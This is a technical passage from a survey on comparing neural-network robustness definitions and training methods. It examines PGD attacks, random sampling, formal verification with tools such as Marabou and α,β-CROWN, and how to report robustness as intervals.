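| SR, δ = 1 | 1 | No |
| LR, L = 100 | 10 | No |
| LR, L = 10 | 1 | Yes |

If SR training with δ = 1 did as well as LR training with L = 10, the tighter limit would explain LR's advantage. If LR training with L = 100 beat SR training with δ = 10, the form of the definition would matter too. The form might matter because LR is stricter inside the ball, but training would benefit only if PGD visited points there.

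Smaller scores alone could have improved the LR-trained network's SR result, but not its CR result. The rise in CR from 2.0% to 34.0% is therefore the best evidence in the table that LR training made the network more robust.

SCR training had the opposite problem, because a threshold of 0.52 is very loose on a scale from −100 to 100. Ordinary training probably pushes most true-class scores above 0.52, so the penalty would have almost no effect. This may be why the SCR-trained network differed from the baseline by only one image on both SR and CR. A threshold of 0.52 on softmax probabilities would have been a much better test of SCR training.

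### Why LR failed on every image

None of the networks satisfied LR on any image in either dataset, not even the network that satisfied SR on every Fashion-MNIST image. This could mean that Marabou found a counterexample every time, that it ran out of time, or that it was solving the wrong problem. Casadio and colleagues describe LR as not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, which suggests that the solver's limits caused at least some of the zeros.

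In a later study, *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) couldn't express LR directly because limitations in Marabou prevented them from including the distance between the two inputs in their formula. They instead verified a form of SR, with a fixed limit on how far the output could move. They set this limit to L/ε, although LR implies a limit of Lε. At a radius of 0.001, L/ε is a million times as large as Lε, so their results don't show whether LR holds for the L they list.

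Under L∞, LR can be written with linear inequalities. A violation means that some score has moved by more than L times the movement of every pixel, and each of these comparisons is linear once the sign of the score's movement is fixed. If the solver treats "more than" as "at least", every image fails, because the clean image counts as a violation when its score and pixels have all moved by 0.

The same thing happens if the property measures the output's distance from the label. An early version of Casadio and colleagues' paper defines LR this way, then argues that the clean output is the better reference. At x = x̂, the label-based definition allows no distance, so the network's scores would have to match the label exactly. Casadio and colleagues may have used the corrected definition in their experiments, but the zeros alone don't show whether they did.

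A simple gradient calculation can show whether LR really fails. A ReLU network is linear close to almost every image, so its gradients give the exact ratio of output change to input change for very small perturbations. Under L∞, the largest ratio is the sum of the absolute derivatives of one score with respect to all 784 pixels, for whichever of the ten scores has the highest sum. If this sum is above 10, LR with L = 10 fails at that image, provided the pixels have room to move in the required directions. That takes an average absolute derivative of just over 10/784, or about 0.013, which seems likely for a baseline network with scores in the tens. Many of the zeros are therefore probably genuine, but this calculation would have shown which ones.

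### Four properties of a drone controller

Flinkow and colleagues compared training methods on a regression problem. Their network steers a small gliding drone, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, by shifting its centre of mass. It takes six measurements of the drone's speed, angle and position, and outputs one number between 0.181 and 0.193. The drone should follow the line y = −x.

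They trained separate controllers for four properties:

- Far above the line, the controller must make the drone pitch down.
- Close to the line and at a suitable angle, it must give an intermediate output.
- Just above the line, when the drone is moving fast and pitching down quickly, it must make the drone pitch up.
- Close to the line, it must satisfy LR with L = 0.3.

For each property, they trained one controller with DL2 and others with fuzzy logics. The table gives each controller's constraint security under PGD for the property it was trained on, with the best fuzzy logic in the last column.

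| Property | Ordinary training | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line | 34.38% | 98.44% | 98.44% |
| Close to the line | 0% | 95.31% | 85.94% |
| Fast and pitching down | 0% | 95.31% | 92.19% |
| LR | 0% | 71.88% | 93.75% |

DL2 leads on two of the four properties, the fuzzy logic leads on LR, and they tie on the fourth. Someone who tested only LR would recommend the fuzzy logic, the opposite of what the other three properties support.

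The test set seems to contain only 64 points, since every percentage in the table and every random-sampling result is a multiple of 1/64. For example, 71.88% is 46 out of 64. Kessler and colleagues, who introduced the drone problem, recorded 24 controller decisions in each of nine simulated flights, or 216 in total. A test set of 64 would be about 30% of those. Many of the test points would then come from the same flight, moments apart, and would provide less information than 64 independent points.

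On the 64 test points, DL2 leads by only two on the fast-descent property, 61 to 59. It leads by six on the close-to-the-line property, which is suggestive but still weak evidence. The fuzzy logic leads by 14 on LR, which is much harder to attribute to chance in the test set. That lead could still come from chance in training, since the table lists only one result for each combination of logic and property.

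The controllers also differed in accuracy. The root mean square error was 0.00036 with ordinary training. For LR, it rose to 0.00185 with DL2 and 0.00217 with the fuzzy logic. The controller's output range is only 0.012 wide, so these errors were about 3%, 15% and 18% of the range, respectively.

This matters most for LR, because a controller that barely reacts to its inputs satisfies LR easily. A controller that always output the middle value would score 100% on LR, with an error of about 0.0035 if the correct outputs covered the range evenly. The fuzzy-trained controller has more than half that error. Its better LR score may come partly from reacting less to its inputs, and a DL2 controller trained to the same error might score just as well.

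The written properties also need checking. Flinkow and colleagues' formula for "moving fast" requires the drone's local x-velocity to be −0.3 or lower, but they list its range as 0.97 to 3.49. No valid input satisfies the formula, so every controller would pass automatically. The ordinary controller scored 0%, so the experiment must have used a different formula, most likely one with the y-velocity that Kessler and colleagues use.

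Two studies can get very different results even when they test the same property. In Flinkow and colleagues' study, the ordinary controller violated the fast-descent property at every random point they tried. Kessler and colleagues' verifier proved that their ordinary controller satisfied it. The results could both be right, because Kessler and colleagues' controller was much smaller, with hidden layers of six and four neurons instead of 64 and 32, and the input regions also differed. These differences also mean that training methods can't be ranked by comparing one score from each study.

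Kessler and colleagues also tested whether training for LR helps with their weaker, SR-like property. At a radius of 0.001 and the strictest limit, they proved the property on 17.0% of training points with ordinary training and 23.9% with LR training. This gain is much smaller than the one Casadio and colleagues found. The LR-trained controller also kept a simulated drone within 2 metres of its path after 20 seconds, while the ordinary one did not. Kessler and colleagues warn that this might be partly because the controllers weren't equally accurate, and recommend comparing controllers with equal accuracy on test data.

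### More recent comparisons

In 2026, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues compared several logics on SCR and CR, training each network for the definition they tested it on. For SCR on MNIST, STL and their own logic, QLL, both reached 93.4% in formal verification, while DL2 reached 24.2%. For CR, QLL reached 46.0%, DL2 10.4% and STL 0%.

STL and QLL had to tie on SCR because SCR is a single comparison between a score and a threshold, and the two logics translate comparisons in the same way. They differ in how they handle "and", which CR needs because it compares the true class with every other class. The radii were also different, 0.1 for SCR and 0.2 for CR, so the drop from 93.4% to 46.0% doesn't measure how much harder CR is.

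These experiments used five training runs for each method. For CR, the DL2-trained networks had an average constraint security of 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 34.0 points, so a single run could have ranked DL2 near the top or near the bottom.

Other recent studies compare worst-case robustness with probabilistic robustness, which depends on how often a random perturbation changes the prediction. Probabilistic robustness is close to constraint accuracy for CR. *PRBench* (2025) evaluates 13 training methods on both measures, along with clean accuracy and training efficiency. It reports that adversarial training often improves probabilistic robustness even though it is designed to withstand attacks.

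The two measures can still favour different networks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) trains networks for probabilistic robustness and compares them with networks trained by six other methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Its networks had the best probabilistic robustness on both datasets and both architectures, and their lead grew with the radius. But they did somewhat worse under PGD and another gradient attack than networks with standard adversarial training.

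The paper explains the loss by saying that standard adversarial training overfits to unusual worst cases. That is reasonable if the perturbations come from sensor noise, but if they come from an attacker, the unusual cases are the ones that matter, and the drop under PGD is a real disadvantage.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares two networks by their local Lipschitz constants and by how often PGD makes them fail. One network was trained normally, and the other was trained with a penalty on large derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Both measures use the same test points and the same eight L2 radii, from 1/256 to 1/2. This avoids some of the mismatches in earlier work, though dividing each image's clean margin by its local Lipschitz constant would also have removed the effect of output scale.

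### A procedure for a fair comparison

A fair comparison should change one thing at a time. For training methods and definitions of robustness, a tester could work as follows:

1. Choose the definitions, the norm, the radius and the output scale before looking at any results. SR and LR should both use softmax probabilities or both use logits, with the same norm.
2. Match the limits. For SR and LR, set L = δ/ε in both training and testing.
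3. Train every method on the same architecture and data, with several penalty weights and at least five random starts for each weight.
4. Compare networks with similar clean accuracy, or plot robustness against clean accuracy for all the weights.
5. Attack every network with the same set of attack losses, including one designed for each definition, and increase the search effort until the scores level off.
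6. Check every counterexample against all the definitions, and use the same networks for any formal verification.
7. Report a full table, with a row for each training method and a column for each definition, and include clean accuracy.

SR and SCR have no exact equivalent of L = δ/ε because they restrict different things. A practical solution is to choose a moderately robust reference network outside the comparison, and set δ and η so that it passes each test on half of the images. Suppose network A then scores 70% on SR and 55% on SCR, while network B scores 60% and 65%. The two tests rank the networks differently, and this can't be because one test is much easier than the other for an average network.

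The tester can compute the SR score for every δ from the same attack, because an attack that maximises the output distance doesn't depend on δ. The tester records the largest distance the attack finds on each image, and the score for any δ is the share of images whose largest distance is no more than δ. If the largest distances on five images are 0.5, 2, 3, 8 and 15, the score is 20% at δ = 1, 60% at δ = 5 and 80% at δ = 10. The lowest true-class score on each image gives the SCR score at every limit in the same way, and the largest ratio gives the LR score. If one network scores higher at every reasonable limit, the choice among those limits doesn't affect the ranking.

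Checking clean accuracy is most important under SR and LR, because neither definition uses the label. Flinkow and colleagues trained two MNIST networks for SR that had almost the same constraint security, 92.38% with DL2 and 92.18% with a fuzzy logic. The DL2 network classified 96.96% of clean images correctly, but the fuzzy-logic network classified only 86.27% correctly and so made more than four times as many mistakes. For a controller, the equivalent of clean accuracy is its error on test data.

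The number of test images limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. For a score p measured on n independent images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 90% has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points on 64 images, 2.1 on 200 and 0.3 on 10,000. When two networks are tested on the same images, the tester should also count the images on which only one of them fails. If network A alone fails on 12 images and network B alone fails on 10, the two are practically tied, no matter how many images both pass.

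## Checking attack results by random sampling and formal verification

A PGD score depends on how well the search went, so it helps to compare it with results from random sampling and formal verification, which work differently.

### Why random points miss violations

When Flinkow and colleagues tested SR on MNIST, their ordinary network scored 85.64% at random points and 0.49% under PGD. They drew one random point per test image, so the 85.64% estimates the average share of a ball that is free of violations. PGD found a violation in almost every ball.

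Violations that fill about 14% of a ball are easy to find with a few more draws. On other networks they may fill so little of it that no realistic number of draws would hit one. This happens because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. Suppose the margin is linear in the input and each of n pixels affects it equally, with a slope of w or −w. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by nwε. If each pixel instead moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, the average change is zero and its standard deviation is wε√(n/3). The attacker's drop, measured in these standard deviations, is

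$$\frac{nw\varepsilon}{w\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}}=\sqrt{3n}$$

For a 784-pixel image, √(3n) is about 48. If the image's clean margin is only a tenth of the drop an attacker can cause, PGD breaks it easily. To break it, a random perturbation would have to land almost five standard deviations from the average, which happens less than once in a million draws. With six inputs instead of 784, about one draw in three would break it.

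Random sampling can miss many violations, even with only six inputs. On all four drone properties, every controller that Flinkow and colleagues trained with DL2 or a fuzzy logic passed at every random point, yet PGD found violations on between 1 and 18 of the 64 test points. For LR, the DL2 and fuzzy-logic controllers both scored 100% under random sampling, but the fuzzy-logic controller did much better under PGD.

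Passing many random tests is evidence that violations are rare, but an attacker needs only one. If violations fill a share v of the ball, N independent uniform draws all miss them with probability (1 − v)ᴺ. After 1,000 draws without a violation, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that v is below 0.3%.

### When the average is the right measure

If perturbations come from chance, how common violations are may be exactly what the tester wants to know. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with imperfect sensors. Ruling out every harmful input is usually impossible there, and it's enough to make such inputs very unlikely. For a classifier h, they measure the average error over images x̂ with labels y and over random perturbations x of each image:

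$$\mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},y)}\Big[\Pr_{x\sim p(\cdot|\hat{x})}\big(h(x)\neq y\big)\Big]$$

When p is uniform over the ε-ball, this is 1 minus constraint accuracy for CR.

Wang and colleagues also imagine a network that diagnoses disease from scans. It withstands every allowed perturbation on 80% of images, but random noise often fools it on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that gives the right answer under 95% of random perturbations, even if an attacker could fool it on many more images. If "often" means half the time, the first network gives a wrong diagnosis 10% of the time under random noise, and their preferred one 5%.

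The average error over images is also easier to estimate than the error on a single image with very rare failures, which takes specialised methods to estimate accurately. Fragile images contribute most of the average error, and sampling errors on different images tend to cancel. Wang and colleagues found that one random perturbation per image was often enough to estimate the average.

The choice of noise matters more. Uniform noise changes each pixel independently, whereas a badly adjusted scanner might brighten a whole region. Such correlated changes don't necessarily cancel out, so they can do far more damage at the same L∞ size. Wang and colleagues report that robustness to one noise distribution carried over well to others, but a tester who knows what noise to expect should still sample it.

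### What a verifier decides

A verifier such as Marabou takes a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, it then looks for an input that meets the first condition but whose output breaks the second, or shows that none exists. To check CR on one image, the input condition describes the ε-ball and the output condition says that the true class has the highest score. There are three possible outcomes:

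- **Proved:** no counterexample exists anywhere in the ball.
- **Disproved:** the verifier returns a counterexample, which the tester can check by running the network on it.
- **Unknown:** the verifier reaches its time limit, or its method is too coarse to settle the question.

Verification software often prints "sat" when it finds a counterexample and "unsat" when it proves that none exists, because the query describes a counterexample.

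A verifier covers infinitely many inputs at once by working with ranges. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron receives a − b + 0.3, where the clean values of a and b are both 0.5. At a radius of 0.1, the neuron's input lies between 0.1 and 0.5. This range is entirely positive, so the ReLU passes the input on unchanged and the neuron is linear throughout the ball. At a radius of 0.2, the range is −0.1 to 0.7. The neuron is now unstable, meaning it is off for some inputs in the ball and on for others.

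*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* describes each unstable neuron with a switch a that is either 0 or 1. If the neuron's input s lies between l and u, its output r must satisfy

$$r\ge 0,\qquad r\ge s,\qquad r\le ua,\qquad r\le s-l(1-a)$$

These constraints force r to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal s when a is 1. Once the switches are fixed, the whole problem is linear and fairly easy to solve, but 30 unstable neurons allow about a billion combinations of switch settings. Solvers can usually rule out most combinations in groups, though the work still grows quickly with the number of unstable neurons.

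Verification time depends less on the total number of neurons than on how many are unstable. The same paper compares two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.1. The network trained to lower a provable upper bound on the loss had 121 unstable neurons on average and took 3.5 seconds per image. The network trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training had 546 unstable neurons and took 136 seconds. A third network had ten times as many neurons but took 46 seconds, because only 312 were unstable. The verified share alone can therefore favour a network that is easy to verify over an equally robust one that is harder to verify.

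Some verifiers save time by replacing the set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set. If the larger set contains no violation, the property holds. If it contains one, the answer is unknown, because the violation may not be a real output of the network. These methods are called incomplete, and they can greatly underestimate robustness. On small MNIST networks, the best one in the paper's comparison proved robustness only up to less than half of the true breaking distance under L∞. A complete verifier would eventually reach an answer for every image, but with a time limit it also leaves some unknown.

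### The first exact results on MNIST

The same 2017 paper was the first to determine an MNIST classifier's exact robust error under L∞. At a radius of 0.1, the error was 4.38%. PGD had found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the 10,000 test images, so it had missed 27 vulnerable ones. The best earlier proof had shown only that the error was at most 5.82%.

PGD missed more at larger radii. The table shows four networks with the same architecture, each trained for the radius in its row.

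| Radius | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 points |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 points |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 points |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 points |

PGD most often missed adversarial examples when the nearest one was only just inside the ball. A better attack might have missed fewer, but the exact figures were still needed to establish that PGD was almost right at a radius of 0.1 and ten points off at 0.4.

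### One property attacked through two losses

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues provide a much clearer example of what verification can reveal. They trained small MNIST networks for CR at a radius of 0.2, using several differentiable logics. They then attacked each network in two ways, keeping the definition and radius the same. One attack used the loss from the logic used to train the network, and the other used the loss from QLL, the logic they had designed themselves.

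Each network had two convolutional layers, with four and eight channels, followed by two fully connected layers. Both attacks used Auto-PGD with 20 steps and two restarts. Marabou then had 30 seconds per image to prove or disprove CR. The verified networks were the same ones that had been attacked, unlike in the work of Casadio and colleagues. Across all experiments, verification took almost nine days of computing and training less than four.

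The table gives averages over five random seeds.

| Training | Passed at random points | Survived own loss | Survived QLL loss | Proved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Product | 95.3% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Yager | 94.8% | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.6% | 92.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
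| DL2 | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| STL | 85.0% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 95.9% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

When each network is measured under its own loss, the four fuzzy-logic networks (Gödel, product, Yager and Łukasiewicz) take the top four places and the QLL network comes last. Measuring every network under the QLL loss nearly reverses the ranking, with the QLL network first and the fuzzy-logic networks in the bottom four places. Formal verification supports the ranking under the QLL loss. For the fuzzy-logic networks, Marabou proved CR on none of the images and disproved it on at least 99.5%.

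The Gödel network scored 94.7% under attack, barely below its 95.3% at random points. Its loss is flat wherever the property holds, so the attack had no gradient to follow there and did little more than sample at random.

The SCR results isolate this effect because DL2's loss for SCR is the same as QLL's except that it replaces every negative value with zero. On the DL2-trained MNIST network, at a radius of 0.1, the attack with QLL's loss found violations on 37.3% of images, while the attack with DL2's loss found none. On Fashion-MNIST, at a radius of 0.2, QLL's loss found violations on 60.6% of images and DL2's found none.

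The study's main results are easy to misread because they list the ordinary network's score under the QLL loss beside the other networks' scores under their own losses. Gödel training raises robustness from 0.0% to 0.3% when both networks are tested with the same attack, but the listed scores make it seem to rise from 0.0% to 94.7%.

### Does the QLL loss favour the QLL network?

Although the common attack uses the logic of one competitor, QLL, it can't have made the fuzzy-logic networks look worse than they are, because a valid counterexample disproves robustness no matter which loss found it. A more serious concern is that the attack may miss more violations on the QLL network, which was trained against the same loss. Marabou's proofs limit how much this could matter. Marabou proved that the QLL network's average is at least 46.0%, while the runner-up, DL2, averaged only 23.1% under the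 QLL attack.

For CR, the QLL loss is also less unusual than its name suggests. It combines the score differences between each class and the true class y into

$$\frac{1}{p}\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{\,p(z_i-z_y)}\Big)$$

where p is a setting that makes the loss behave more like a maximum as it grows. At p = 1, this is exactly cross-entropy. At p = 5, the value used for the QLL network in the table, it is cross-entropy on logits multiplied by 5, divided by 5 at the end.

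QLL training for CR is very close to standard adversarial training with an added loss on clean images. The comparison includes no network trained with standard adversarial training, since its "ordinary" network was trained without adversarial examples. The results therefore show that QLL's loss works much better than the other logics' losses, but not that it beats standard adversarial training.

An attack on the plain margin is also missing, and it might have lowered the QLL network's 67.8%. Multiplying logits by 5 makes cross-entropy saturate at margins one-fifth as large.

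The QLL loss is also not always the stronger attack. In another experiment, networks had to report exactly one face from each opposite pair in photographs of dice. The STL-trained network withstood attacks using the STL loss on 41.8% of images and attacks using the QLL loss on 44.7%. With only 68 test images, that difference is about two images, but it is a good reason to keep the counterexamples from both attacks.

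The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad ranking. The attacks covered the full test set, while Marabou checked only a random subset. Marabou's averages are almost all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that it checked 100 images per network. If so, the choice of images alone gives a percentage near 50% a standard error of about five percentage points.

Results also varied widely between seeds, sometimes for reasons other than robustness. For the QLL network, the standard deviation across seeds was 4.0 points for the attack score, 23.2 for the proved share and 28.8 for the unknown share. The five networks were probably about equally robust, but some were much harder to verify than others.

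Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues write that the gap between attack and verification results is consistently smaller with QLL. For CR on MNIST, this is true only when each network is attacked using its own loss. When all networks are attacked using the QLL loss, the gap is 21.8 points for the QLL network, 12.7 for DL2, 8.2 for STL and at most 0.3 for the fuzzy logics. A network that fails under attack on almost every input has a small gap because almost no inputs are left to verify.

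Many of the QLL network's unknown images may have violations that Marabou didn't find in time. Marabou disproved CR on 24.0% of the subset it checked, while the attack found violations on 32.2% of the full test set. When the radius was halved to 0.1, Marabou proved CR on 88.2% of its subset and left only 0.8% unknown.

### Clothing and footwear

The ranking also changes on the Fashion-MNIST property that forbids confusing clothing with footwear but allows confusion within each group. The radius is 0.1.

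| Training | Passed at random points | Survived own loss | Survived QLL loss | Proved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| DL2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| STL | 99.9% | 99.8% | 56.2% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| QLL | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |

Random sampling does not distinguish even the ordinary network from the others. When PGD attacks each of the three trained networks using that network's own loss, their scores are within a point of each other, with QLL last. When the attack uses the common loss, QLL leads by 37 points. Formal verification also puts QLL first, and the share of images it proves safe for QLL is far higher than DL2 and STL could reach even if every image with an unknown result were safe. The QLL network is slightly less accurate on clean images, at 85.2% compared with 86.9% for DL2.

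The common attack seems to have missed violations on the ordinary network. Marabou disproved the property on 79.2% of its subset, while the attack found violations on only 64.2% of the test set. These figures should be treated with some caution because the reported proved share of 19.0% has a standard deviation of zero, and five separately trained networks are very unlikely to match exactly.

Changing QLL's setting from p = 5 to p = 1 raised the share of images proved robust from 87.2% to 97.4%, but the attack score rose only from 99.0% to 99.4%. Most of the gain came from images whose robustness had been unknown, so looking only at the proved share would have overstated the improvement in robustness.

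### How far verifiers reach in 2026

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower bounds for each layer on a graphics processor and splits unstable neurons into cases when the bounds are too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems settled.

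A verifier won't necessarily settle 94% of images on other networks. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 problems, and some of those let the attacker change just one pixel. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each and were tested at a radius of 1/255. The transformer benchmark also excluded most images that PGD could break and those that a simple verifier could prove robust.

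Six image classifiers that one of the organisers trained to be easy to verify give a better guide. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of the 10,000 test images. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems (5%), and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing. Complete checks of a whole test set are possible well beyond MNIST, but they still take a lot of computation and work best on networks trained to be verified.

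The competition also shows that PGD is most useful for finding counterexamples. The entry SuperSimple ran PGD first and then tried a quick, incomplete proof. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It also took part in fewer benchmarks, 17 compared with 24, so some of the shortfall may come from networks it couldn't handle.

Verifiers can also return incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which running the network easily exposes. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers, such as logic puzzles encoded as networks, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

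Rounding can also make a proof invalid for the deployed network. Many verifiers use a model of the network with exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step. When two scores are almost equal, the rounded network may predict a different class from the exact one. The organisers treat counterexamples separately if they meet the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001. For CR, a tester can avoid most of these borderline cases by using the verifier to prove that the margin stays above a small positive number.

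The latest version of the standard format for verifiers, VNN-LIB 2.0, now allows linear arithmetic and several copies of a network in one property. This should make LR under L∞ much easier to state, though not necessarily faster to prove.

### Reporting the result as an interval

The clearest way to combine an attack with a verifier is to run both on the same images. Let V be the number of images on which the verifier proves the property, and D the number with a checked counterexample from any source. The remaining U images are unknown. For N images in total, constraint satisfaction lies in the interval

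$$\frac{V}{N}\ \le\ \mathrm{CSat}\ \le\ \frac{V+U}{N}=1-\frac{D}{N}$$

Suppose PGD breaks 70 of 200 images. The tester gives the other 130 to a verifier, which proves 90 robust, finds counterexamples for 10 and times out on 30. PGD alone would have given a score of 65%. With the verifier's results, the score is between 45% and 60%, because 15% of the images remain undecided. Running PGD first means the verifier doesn't have to check images that are easy to break.

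Intervals can change the conclusion of a comparison. The table shows two of the competition's CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ radius of 2/255, counting every timeout as unknown.

| Network | Proved | Unknown | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider version | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The wider network could be more robust than the standard network because their intervals overlap, even though the standard network's proved share is almost six points higher. The wider network's true share is at least 60.28%, and the verifier left more of its images unresolved. Proving that one network is more robust on these images requires the bottom of its interval to be above the top of the other's.

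For the MNIST networks trained for CR, the same approach gives provisional intervals of 46.0% to 67.8% for QLL and 10.4% to 23.1% for DL2. The intervals don't overlap, so QLL leads whether or not the unknown images are robust. However, the two ends of each interval come from different sets of images and are averages over seeds. An interval for each seed, with both ends measured on the same images, would be more reliable.

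More search effort can lower the upper end of an interval, and more verification time can raise the lower end. Neither removes the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of images, so the report should also give the number of images (N) and a standard error for each end. Constraint accuracy should go in a separate column, with a description of the noise, because it can be well above the interval without contradicting it. If a network is too large for the verifier to prove anything, the interval starts at zero, so a PGD score of 57% becomes "0% to 57%".
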